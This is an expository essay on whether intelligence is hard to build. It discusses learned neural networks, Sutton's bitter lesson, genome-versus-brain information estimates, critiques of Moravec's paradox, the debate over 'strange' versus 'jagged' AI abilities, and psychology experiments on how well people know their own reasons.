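This method is gradient descent, and engineers use refined versions of it to train language models. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment. The training program then adjusts every number in the model slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next fragment more probable. According to *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, current models have about 1% as many of these numbers as the brain has synapses.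 That is about 10¹² numbers, which at one byte each take up 8 × 10¹² binary digits, 8,000 times the most that Turing expected a machine to need. Much smaller models can also hold a conversation, so some of this storage is surplus. But Turing also thought that the computers of his time were probably fast enough, and he clearly anticipated the method better than the amount of computing it would take.

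People who build language models often compare the work to gardening. The Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg points out in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) that someone can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it without knowing how a tomato plant works. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes AI systems as grown more than built, a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. Developers set the conditions for growth, but they can't predict the exact structure that results or say precisely why a model produces one word rather than another.

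The comparison with gardening supports the idea that people can produce something they don't understand. It is weaker evidence that building intelligence is easy, because a tomato seed contains a genome that no gardener could have written. If a learning system has to be as complex as a seed, learning saves its builders much less work.

Engineers do not always understand the learner either. Researchers found SwiGLU, a widely used component of language models, by a kind of blind trial and error. The paper that introduced it offers no explanation for why it works and attributes its success to "divine benevolence". Turing hoped experimenters would trace a weakness to its cause and fix it, but here they worked more like natural selection, keeping whatever did well.

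Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*. This refutes the claim that nobody can build intelligence without first understanding it. It doesn't show that building it this way is quick, since natural selection took hundreds of millions of years.

### The bitter lesson

Turing could only hope that learning would work better than writing the knowledge in by hand, but by 2019 there was a track record to examine. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that the same pattern had repeated in one field of AI after another. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which was satisfying and helped at first, but then progress levelled off. Eventually, methods that made better use of cheap computation overtook these programs.

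Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. His first case is chess. Many researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game into computers, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue won in 1997 by massive search, complaining that people didn't play that way. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, while others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of unseen states and estimate the probabilities from data. The statistical methods won, and deep learning later beat them with even less human knowledge. Computer vision researchers had looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but gave up these methods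 when neural networks did better.

Sutton calls the contents of the mind "tremendously, irredeemably complex", which is at least as strong as any description of them by Minsky or Yudkowsky. But he concludes that researchers should stop trying to put those contents into machines and should build in only the methods that can discover them. Two kinds of method, search and learning, seem to improve without limit as computation grows. Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of "building in how we think we think". Introspection gives them a simplified picture of their own thinking, and they then spend years programming that picture into machines.

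Sutton chose his four fields in hindsight, and he does not try to count the cases in which human knowledge stayed useful. His own account of vision includes one. Modern image networks still use convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in the picture. A detector for a patch of 3 × 3 pixels has nine adjustable numbers, while a separate detector for each position in a million-pixel picture would require nine million. Engineers built in this sharing because they knew that a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right corner. Sutton's lesson is therefore better as advice to build in very little knowledge than as a rule against building in any.

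How easy intelligence is to build also depends on the price of computing. Sutton attributes the pattern to the exponential fall in that price, which means that a method that wastes computation today may be the best one in ten years. Intelligence could therefore be easy to design and still impossible to build with the computers of 1950 or 1980.

DeepMind's work on Go provides a more direct comparison than Sutton's histories. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and no hand-made descriptions of the board. After three days of playing against itself, it was better than any person, and it became the strongest version yet. Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, emphasised that discarding everything people had learned about Go over centuries had improved the program. DeepMind also changed the design,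 replacing two neural networks with one, so dropping the human games was not the only difference, but the program did not need those games to surpass people.

But Go is unusually well suited to machine learning. The rules are fixed, a computer can always determine who has won, and a program can play itself any number of times. A machine that has to understand a conversation can't practice under these conditions.

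For language, the main evidence came from GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. In *Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern pointed out that it had acquired its abilities from raw text that no one had labelled. Training it was expensive for deep learning but cheap compared with government programmes and large scientific projects, so someone could afford to make a much bigger one. Its design was also old and had known flaws, so it could be improved. Gwern inferred that large models of this kind would become vital parts of future AI systems and would supply them with general knowledge of the world. Companies have since trained far larger models, which are far more capable.

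### How much a genome can specify

Human beings are another test of whether a simple learner is enough, because a person starts as a single cell. Erdil compares the information in an adult brain with the information in the genome. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses has a strength that takes one byte to record, the strengths take up

100,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 100 terabytes.

The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. There are four possibilities for each, so each one carries 2 bits, and there are 8 bits in a byte:

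3,000,000,000 × 2 ÷ 8 = 750,000,000 bytes, or 750 megabytes.

Erdil gives a lower figure, 400 megabytes, but the conclusion is the same. The brain can store over 130,000 times as much information as the genome. The genome has only about one bit for every 17,000 synapses, and it also has to specify the rest of the body.

The genome therefore cannot list the strengths of the brain's connections. Erdil concludes that the genome specifies general features, such as the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and that each person learns the rest. This is close to Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a notebook. It also weakens the argument from shared genetic machinery, because much of what an adult brain contains would come from experience.

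Still, a short set of instructions can produce a large structure if the structure repeats. For example, the genome can use much the same instructions for the cells at every point of the retina. So although the genome is too small to hold a separate value for each synapse, it could set a great many connections without any learning, as long as they followed a pattern.

The genome's 750 megabytes is also a large amount of information. Erdil says 4 megabytes can store about a million English words. At that rate, the whole genome could store nearly 190 million words, and even 1% of it could store nearly two million. That leaves plenty of room for the specific complexity that Yudkowsky thought a mind needed. Erdil also notes that a person's genome compresses to 4 megabytes, but this works only because people share nearly all their DNA. The 4 megabytes measure how much one person's genome differs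 from another's, and the plan for a brain is mostly in the part they share.

### A lifetime of computation, and the search before it

Erdil also estimates how much computation it takes to train a brain. It performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, and a person of about thirty has lived for roughly a billion (10⁹) seconds:

10¹⁴ × 10⁹ = 10²³ operations at the low end, and 10¹⁶ × 10⁹ = 10²⁵ at the high end.

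The estimate treats each firing of a synapse as about one multiplication and one addition, which could be too high or too low. Some forecasters use figures like these to predict when human-level AI will arrive, which requires further assumptions. The figures do suggest that learning to think like an adult does not need an impossible amount of computing. When Erdil wrote the essay in December 2024, the leading AI systems had already used more computation and much more data in training than a brain does.

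However, this is only the computation needed to educate one child whose brain already has a good design, and that design first had to evolve. Erdil describes evolution as a search over ways to build and train a neural network, with each life testing one design. Suppose, for illustration, that the last part of the search took a thousand generations of 10,000 people each. That is 10⁷ lives, and at 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations per life, the total is between 10³⁰ and 10³² operations. Most of the search happened earlier, in animals with smaller brains.

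Engineers do not have to repeat all of evolution's search. They can test a design without waiting a generation for the result, and they can borrow ideas from the brain, as the inventors of neural networks did. But nobody knows how much of the search they can skip.

Erdil's own comparison suggests that in 2024 AI researchers had not yet found everything that evolution found. If AI systems had more computation and data than people but were still worse overall, the brain must have had better algorithms. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern discusses the same puzzle of why neural networks need orders of magnitude more data than people do, and considers none of the proposed explanations satisfactory. One is that people learn from several senses together, but adding other kinds of data to text has not greatly changed how quickly models improve as they grow. Gwern is also unconvinced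 by LeCun's argument from the amount of data that reaches the eyes.

So the simple learners engineers have found are probably worse than the one people inherit. They can still produce a very capable system, because engineers can compensate by giving them a thousand lifetimes of reading.

### Why unexplained abilities seem impossible for machines

People who think creativity takes a gift that nobody can explain overestimate how hard AI is to build. As Minsky reconstructed their reasoning in his 1982 essay, they believe that people can explain whatever a machine does, and they conclude that no machine can be creative.

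Minsky rejected the first step, because people may one day explain creativity even if nobody can today. Learned systems have since undermined the second step as well. The developers of a language model cannot explain in detail how it writes a poem, so the model would count as creative if being inexplicable were the mark of creativity.

Minsky thought that a genius needs the common sense everyone shares, plus intense interest, skill and enough confidence to ignore scorn, none of which is rare by itself. Geniuses might also have found better ways to learn. A child who happens to think about how to learn, and not just about how to fill a pail with sand, may find a method that helps them find more. A small accident in childhood could then grow into a very large difference between adults. If this guess is right, a machine with ordinary common sense and a good way of improving its own learning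 would already have most of what it needed for creative work.

The habit of calling a program's methods "tricks" has a similar source. Bobrow's algebra program, STUDENT, could solve problems like this one: Bill's father's uncle is twice as old as Bill's father. In two years Bill's father will be three times as old as Bill. Their three ages add up to 92. How old is Bill? (He is 8, his father is 28 and the uncle is 56.) To solve it, STUDENT used the guess that "is" means "equals". It had no information about what an uncle is, and detected only that the phrase "Bill's father's uncle" resembled "Bill's father".

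Most people who hear this conclude that the program did not really understand the problem. Minsky wondered whether human understanding might also consist of tricks, only many more of them. A person can recognise three things by counting them, matching them one to one with a familiar set of three, or seeing a shape. None of these methods is the real meaning of "three", and a person who gets stuck with one can switch to another. STUDENT had little ability to switch methods, and it was right only some of the time. These limits, not the fact that its programmers could see how it worked, are a good reason to say that it understood very little.

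Minsky returned to the subject in *Over-rating Consciousness*, a section of his book *The Emotion Machine*, where he argued that consciousness seems mysterious largely because people exaggerate how much they perceive. They do this even with eyesight. Most people believe that everything in front of them is in focus at once. But someone who looks at a fingertip while trying to read a distant sign will see two signs, both too blurred to read. The eye normally refocuses so fast that nobody notices it happening. Minsky thought that people are just as wrong about how much they can see inside their minds, where they work like someone clicking on a menu with no knowledge of the machinery that carries out the command. (The psychologist Nick Chater goes further and denies that the mind has hidden depths at all.)

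If people have too high an opinion of their own thinking, they will set the standard for machines too high. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", the habit of comparing other minds with an inflated picture of our own. Minsky thought that most of what people believe about their own minds is guesswork, so people's explanations of how they reached an answer might not match what happened in their minds. Critics might still take such a mismatch in a chatbot, if researchers found one, as proof that it does not reason as people do. A fair comparison would use measurements of human performance, such as the error rates that Dreyfuss and Raux collected on mathematics problems.

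This correction applies only where people are worse at something than they imagine. Nearly everyone can walk across a cluttered room, so a robot that falls over while trying does fall short of human ability. The argument from mystery removes a bad reason for thinking AI impossible, but it doesn't provide a method for building it. Evidence for a method has to come from the learning systems themselves.

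### Whether language models refute the case for complexity

Large language models look like a counterexample to Yudkowsky's 2002 description of intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He expected every search for a single simple principle to fail, but most of these models' abilities come from training one kind of network to predict text. A handful of people at Google designed that network, the transformer, and its central step takes a few sentences to describe. For each word fragment, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the fragment's query with the keys of the fragments it can refer to, and takes in more of the values of those that match better. By repeating this through many layers, with some other fairly simple calculations in between, a trained model can translate, write programs and hold a conversation.

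Yudkowsky's sentence makes one claim about what a finished mind is like and another about what its builders must supply. The claim about the finished mind has held up well. A trained model contains around a trillion numbers, and researchers who look inside have so far explained how it represents some concepts and does some simple tasks, as Quanta Magazine reports. The claim about builders has not held up, because training produced whatever subsystems a model has.

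Yudkowsky has largely accepted this. In 2008 he still dismissed neural networks, saying they had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years. He later lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, and wrote in the essay on AlphaGo Zero that "reality held a more extreme position than I did". In an online discussion in September 2021, he said he had been very unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise. According to the website for the 2025 book, past progress in AI has not required much understanding of intelligence.

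Yudkowsky was right about another kind of complexity. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might improve, he dismissed Cyc, Lenat's long project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, as having no knowledge of the real world. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores their predictions, judges that Yudkowsky was obviously right, since language models far surpass Cyc and don't need its contents. But he wrongly thought that if people could not type the knowledge in, they would have to design an elaborate mind to acquire it.

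Yudkowsky has not concluded that intelligence is simple. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, he and Soares compare today's AI to alchemy and hope that a mature science of it, comparable to chemistry, is possible. An alchemist could make useful substances without knowing why the recipe worked. Similarly, a language model can be fairly easy to produce and very hard to understand.

One objection is that language models have only moved the complexity into their training text, which is less raw than the light that falls on a camera. People wrote this text using abilities that evolution and experience had given them, and a program that learns to predict their explanations and arguments will pick up some of the patterns that these abilities produce. On this account, a simple learner can copy existing complexity, but nobody has shown that it could create a general intelligence from scratch. AlphaGo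 Zero did learn without human examples, but only in a board game with few rules.

The objection seems correct, but it is weaker support for the view that AI is hard than it first appears. Builders can use text that people have already written, so it doesn't matter to them that writing it took very complex minds. It does matter for skills that people have seldom recorded, such as tying a shoe, though a simple learner may acquire even these if it can practise by itself and check the results, as it can in Go.

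## The view that human difficulty says little about machines

People who think AI is harder to build than it looks and people who think it is easier both start from how thinking feels, then correct for it in opposite directions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, doubts that human difficulty is a useful place to start. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, he argues that how hard a task is for people does not predict how hard it will be for AI. Erdil makes the slightly weaker claim that human difficulty "at best weakly correlates" with difficulty for AI.

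A correlation measures how closely two quantities go together. It is 1 when they rise together perfectly, 0 when there is no such tendency, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. The popular version of Moravec's paradox implies a correlation close to −1 between how hard tasks are for humans and how hard they are for machines, whereas Narayanan and Erdil would expect one much nearer to 0.

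### A pattern that few people had checked

Narayanan describes a simple way to test the popular version: take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and draw a graph. Narayanan found that nobody had done this, although well-known AI researchers and TED speakers repeat the claim as fact. (Researchers have measured the correlation on particular sets of problems, but not on a sample of tasks in general.)

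The trouble lies in choosing the sample. When AI researchers say that the paradox holds, they are thinking of problems that interest AI researchers, and most tasks don't. Narayanan sorts tasks into four groups, with examples like these:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright a picture is | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Reading an undeciphered ancient script |

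Programmers solve thousands of problems like the one about brightness every day, and nobody writes papers about them. Researchers also tend to avoid problems that defeat both people and machines, such as picking hit songs, because they make almost no progress on them. They are much more drawn to soccer, which is a good test of progress because people show that it can be done and machines can't yet do it well. Web search gets attention for a commercial reason, since a machine that does it well saves people a lot of work.

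Something similar happened early in the field's history. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that the two sides in the split behind the "myth" about reasoning each chose tasks that suited their own kind of system. Researchers who thought in terms of continuous quantities chose letters, speech and pictures, while those who thought in terms of symbols chose games, theorems and puzzles. The myth arose because the puzzle-solving programs seemed to be doing something intellectually deeper. By 1971 the two groups were so far apart that an international AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely about pattern recognition.

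An earlier post on an online forum attributed the pattern to memory. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and a computer that can't see a cat is more memorable than a computer that can add two and three. The post listed single-digit arithmetic and drawing simple shapes as easy for both people and computers, and geopolitical forecasting and protein folding as hard for both. The protein folding example is now out of date, because DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the structures of most proteins accurately. The post concluded that human and machine difficulty are not opposites but "just not particularly aligned at all".

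### How leaving out tasks creates a correlation

Neither argument comes with data on how many tasks people ignore or forget. But some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how strong this selection effect could be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four groups, and that people discuss only 10 of the tasks in each group where people and machines agree:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
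|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 100 tasks, 10 discussed | 100 tasks, 100 discussed |
| **Hard for people** | 100 tasks, 100 discussed | 100 tasks, 10 discussed |

Among all 400 tasks, human difficulty is no guide to machine difficulty. Of the 200 that are hard for people, 100 are easy for machines and 100 are hard. When the rows and columns all have equal totals, as they do here, the correlation is the share of tasks on which people and machines agree minus the share on which they differ:

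200/400 − 200/400 = 0.

People discuss only 220 of the tasks, and people and machines agree on just 20 of those:

20/220 − 200/220 = −180/220 ≈ −0.82.

Of the 110 discussed tasks that are hard for people, 100 are easy for machines. Anyone who knew only these tasks would think the popular version was almost always true.

The same habit could even make a positive correlation look negative. Suppose the two groups where people and machines agree have 150 tasks each, and the other two have 50 each. Tasks that are hard for people then tend to be hard for machines, with a correlation of 300/400 − 100/400 = 0.5. If people again discuss only a tenth of the tasks in the agreeing groups, they see 30 agreements and 100 differences, which gives a correlation of −70/130, or about −0.54.

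Selection also happens over time. Narayanan points out that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox, but stopped once deep learning had made machines good at recognising objects. When machines master a task that people find easy, people lose interest in it, so the paradox still looks true because they overlook the counterexamples.

However, the argument doesn't show that the real correlation is zero. Narayanan says the groups that researchers ignore contain endless tasks, so they can't be counted. If adding 2 and 3 were one task and adding 2 and 4 another, sums alone would outnumber all other tasks. The correlation has no definite value until someone decides what counts as a task, and a list of the work that employers pay for could give a very different correlation from a list of exam questions.

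### What counts as easy and hard

Some readers replied that Narayanan had refuted the popular version and not Moravec's own, narrower observation about perception and reasoning. One reader restated Moravec's contrast in terms of information. Each of the 64 squares on a chessboard is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, which 4 binary digits are enough to record, so

64 × 4 = 256 binary digits, or 32 bytes,

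describe where all the pieces are. No practical amount of storage could record the complete physical state of a flower. On this reading, machines do well in worlds that people have already simplified for them and badly in the world as it is. That is more plausible than the popular version, but it exaggerates the problem, because a robot can pick a flower without knowing where all its molecules are.

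Another reader complained that Narayanan's "hard" covers tasks that are difficult to learn, tasks that take a long time and tasks that are merely unpleasant. Learning to play soccer well takes years. Searching the web is easy for anyone who can read, but would take far too long without a search engine. So each of Narayanan's examples of a mismatch could count as either easy or hard for humans, depending on whether one measures difficulty by training, time or errors.

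A commenter on the forum post made a more radical objection. Problems differ enormously in how much computation they need, and the commenter suspected that everything from "easy" to "very difficult" for people usually falls within a factor of ten. On a scale where each step means ten times as much computation, handling 3 symbols, which is easy for people, is at about 0.5, and handling 30, which is very hard, is at about 1.5. Recognising objects might range from 8 for the easiest pictures to 9 for the hardest. A computer at 4 for both tasks would easily handle 30 symbols but fail at even the easiest recognition. It would manage the pictures people find easy and fail at those they find hard only while it was between 8 and 9.

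If this is right, human and machine difficulty could match almost perfectly within each kind of task, and people would rarely notice. It would also explain why Moravec's contrast between kinds of task looked so stark. But the range of human skill is not always so narrow. A chess program beat Hubert Dreyfus, an amateur, in the 1960s, but no program beat the world champion in a match until 1997, when computers were thousands of times faster.

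### Whether reasoning is a separate skill

Narayanan also rejects Moravec's evolutionary explanation, and complains that AI researchers have a history of making things up about the brain. Moravec had praised programs like STRIPS, a planner from the early 1970s that could work out how to stack blocks. Narayanan replies that such programs reason well only in closed domains, where somebody has specified all the rules, and soon go wrong elsewhere. IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, likewise impressed people in demonstrations but disappointed them in real use.

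Reasoning about open-ended problems takes common sense, which believers in Moravec's paradox usually list among the things that are hard for machines. So they can't also say that reasoning is easy for machines, unless they mean only the kind used in chess. Moravec's own account has a similar tension. He held that reasoning works only because much older knowledge of the physical world supports it, but also that abstract thought is not intrinsically very difficult. Narayanan speculates that there may be no separate skill of "abstract" reasoning that a machine could learn without the rest.

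Narayanan's alternative explanation depends on feedback and knowledge, and doesn't mention evolution. A program can play millions of games of chess and find out immediately who won each one, but nobody can tell it immediately and accurately which of a million legal arguments are good. In medicine, it can't reason beyond what people have discovered. People face the same limits. The explanation also implies that AI will not soon become superhuman in open-ended fields, but this forecast doesn't depend on what people find hard.

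Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that reasoning good enough to replace experts in scientific research was still "very much unsolved". That looks too strong for mathematics now that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes prize problem as written, a result Scientific American discusses. But a computer can check a proof, so mathematics has the feedback that legal argument lacks. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a general doubt about machine reasoning than against the explanation based on feedback.

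Narayanan thinks the popular version has also misled people about robots. People expect superhuman reasoning soon because they think reasoning is easy for machines, and they feel safe from sudden advances in robotics because they think movement is hard. Vision seemed hard in the same way until 2012. Narayanan would rather have societies adapt to new abilities than try to predict them, but doesn't expect AI to stop gaining them. In a July conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) asked how people should prepare as AI takes on more of their present work.

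### Strange intelligence

If machines are good and bad at different things from people, it may make no sense to ask how intelligent they are overall. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against the idea that AI is moving up a single scale, from narrow programs through human level to superintelligence. They build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warned that people waiting for a machine that acts just like them could miss the arrival of a far more capable one.

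Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general the wider the range of goals and environments it covers. But there are a vast number of goals and environments, and there is no neutral way to decide how much each one matters. Suppose a machine scores 90 out of 100 at mathematics and 20 at handling objects, while a person scores 60 at both. The person is ahead if the two abilities count equally, since the machine averages 55, but behind if mathematics counts double, which raises the machine's average to about 67.

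The choice of how to weight different abilities matters only because people and machines are each better at some of them. A machine that beat people at everything would score higher under any weighting. A single score also loses little information if abilities rise and fall together, and how far they do so in AI systems has to be measured. The argument against a single score is strongest for today's AI systems, whose abilities are uneven.

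"Human level" is an awkward standard for other reasons. People stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intelligence once machines had mastered it. Newell noticed a longer series of retreats. In the 1940s sceptics denied that machines had purpose, in the 1950s they denied that machines had intelligence, and by the 1960s they sometimes said that machines might solve problems but could never really learn. The standard is also based on an odd selection of abilities. People can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, but few think less of human intelligence for it.

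Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. A machine could behave in familiar ways even if it works in a strange way, and Turing's imitation game requires only the familiar behavior. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either, because it has a different architecture and no history of having to find food or a mate. It should therefore combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make.

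Their main example is the adversarial image, a picture altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make an image-recognition program give a wildly wrong label. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the program never learned the concept. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found in 2019 that these programs respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see. So the program is using a real pattern, though not one a person would use. People also make errors of perception, such as when they see optical illusions, and nobody treats those as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

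So one silly error or one brilliant result isn't enough to judge a machine's overall ability. A high score on an IQ test might go with other abilities in people but with very few of them in a machine. But a system that failed at a large and varied set of tasks would lack general intelligence on Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition.

They go further and predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as human and AI architectures differ. A different architecture is a good reason to expect AI's abilities to be uneven, but a weaker reason to expect the weakest of them to stay below human level, because a machine could be much better than people at some things and only slightly better at the rest.

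### Jagged abilities

Mitchell draws a more sceptical lesson from much the same pattern. Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, describes AI systems that excel at some problems but fail at others that seem similar. In people, skill at one kind of problem is often a good guide to skill at related ones, but this doesn't hold for systems with such jagged abilities.

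One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit smaller than average. The size of the five makes no difference, so he has

44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

Irrelevant details of this kind made every model tested do substantially worse. Mitchell dates this result to 2025, so it applies to the models of that time, and later ones are much better at mathematics. But Mitchell says that puzzling failures have persisted as the systems improved, and quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

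Mitchell suspects the cause is how language models learn. They predict the next word in a text, whereas people explore the world with bodies, curiosity and a stake in what happens. The essay also argues that test scores make the models look better than they are. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen many of the earlier problems. Another network classified skin lesions accurately but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors had more often photographed malignant lesions next to one.

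Chilson and Schwitzgebel would accept much of this. They agree that AI fails in ways people don't and that a test designed for people can't establish how broad a machine's abilities are. But Mitchell thinks the failures point to something missing from language models, and show that any internal model of the world these systems have is unlike ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think AI is unlike us, but they deny that this is in itself a shortcoming. Mitchell is also sympathetic to scholars who would compare AI to a library or a printing press instead of a mind, while Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a strange intelligence might deserve moral concern.

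The ruler example shows why both positions can seem reasonable. The network had found a real pattern in its photographs, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect of a strange intelligence, but the pattern was useless for diagnosing patients photographed without a ruler. A system can be intelligent in its own way and still be unfit for a particular job, and Mitchell's standard is the right one for judging that fitness.

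Both sides expect language models to keep making bizarre mistakes, so more of them would not settle the dispute. A robot that had learned by exploring the world, with drives of its own, would be more informative. If its abilities were still jagged, that would favour Chilson and Schwitzgebel's architectural explanation over Mitchell's appeal to bodies and experience. If a model trained only on text came to make mistakes like those of humans, that would count against both explanations.

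## How much of thinking is hidden from the thinker

Minsky and Moravec disagree about what engineers must understand before they can build an intelligent machine, but they agree that most of the mind's work is hidden from the thinker. Minsky used this idea to explain why common sense looks simple, and Moravec used it to explain why seeing feels effortless. *Why Uncertainty Is Essential for Consciousness* states that the great majority of cognitive processes are unconscious, including those that let a person recognise a cat or walk without falling over.

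It is hard to check whether "the great majority" of mental processes are hidden from the thinker, because nobody knows how to count them. Psychologists can check the narrower question of whether people can correctly report how they did a particular thing. For perception and memory, people mostly can't. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, thought it would be absurd to ask people how much they relied on converging parallel lines to judge a distance. They also borrowed an example from the psychologist George Miller. Most people can give their mother's maiden name immediately, but when asked how they remembered it, they can only say that it came to them.

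Hardly anyone disputes that the processes behind perception and memory are hidden from us. People disagree about whether the same is true of judging, choosing and solving problems. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that several psychologists had claimed it was, but had based the claim only on research into perception and memory. People rarely hesitate when asked why they took a job or why they like a friend, and Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know whether such answers were right.

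### Reasons people give for their choices

In a well-known experiment, researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The passers-by thought they were taking part in a consumer survey, but all four pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

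In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of them chosen to prompt a particular answer later. For example, the pair "ocean–moon" was meant to make students think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

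These students may have been less wrong than they seem. If 20 students in 100 said "Tide" and 10 would have said it anyway, then half of those who gave that answer were right not to mention the word pairs, though nobody could tell which half. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. But they didn't pick well, because their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

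Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices by working out a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. Someone might say they preferred a pair of stockings because it was softer, since being on the right isn't a plausible reason to prefer it. On this account, people are often correct about their own reasons, but only because the plausible cause is often the real one.

A comparison between groups can't show that any particular person's explanation is false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show this with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over a photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter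 secretly handed over the face the person had rejected.

People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Even including cases where people said afterwards that they had noticed something, the total was no more than 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out that people had noticed but were afraid to mention it.

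Most people then explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some could not have been true; one man had chosen a blonde woman but said he had picked her for her dark hair. Others still fitted the original choice, as when someone praised a woman's smile although the woman in the photograph now on the table looked solemn.

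Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with jams and teas as with faces. They secretly switched the products after people had chosen between them. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Choice blindness, as Johansson and his colleagues called the effect, shows that people can sincerely give a reason that played no part in their choice. It's weaker evidence about ordinary explanations, because people who invent a reason after being tricked may still remember the real one when they haven't been. The two kinds of explanation are similar, but that shows only that listeners can't tell them apart.

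### Where people know their own reasons

In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that researchers had greatly exaggerated how much unconscious processes affect decisions. They objected mainly to how researchers tested awareness. To test it fairly, researchers have to ask people about whatever produced the choice, soon enough for them to remember it and in enough detail to pick up what they know.

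The stocking experiment may fail this test. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that shoppers look from left to right and wait to choose until they have seen the later items. If so, position affected only the order in which people examined the stockings. A shopper who preferred the last pair because it felt slightly better at that moment would have been correct to mention its feel and to deny that she chose it for its position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also defends the shoppers, arguing that sceptics are wrong about what introspection is supposed to observe.

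How much people seem to know about their own thinking depends partly on what researchers ask them. In one gambling experiment, players draw cards from four decks, two of which pay well at first but lose money in the long run. In 1997 Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported that players began to avoid the bad decks before they knew which decks were bad. Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the experiment in 2004 with more detailed questions and found that players who were choosing well could usually say which decks were better.

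Some of the evidence for unconscious influences has also failed to replicate. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle". Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated this in 2012 with 120 people, timing them with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found no slowing. In a second experiment people did slow down, but only when the experimenters expected them to. Several other well-known results of this kind, called social priming, have also failed to replicate. This weakens Cameron Berg's case that people are unaware of most of their social thinking, because Berg relied partly on Bargh's work, but it does not affect the evidence about vision or memory.

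*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that people know their own reasons. The researchers asked people to make 100 choices, each between two rental homes described by nine features, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best predicted the choices.

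The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the calculated ones was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between real films. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. The scientists' average guess was 0.44, only three guessed 0.80, and none guessed higher.

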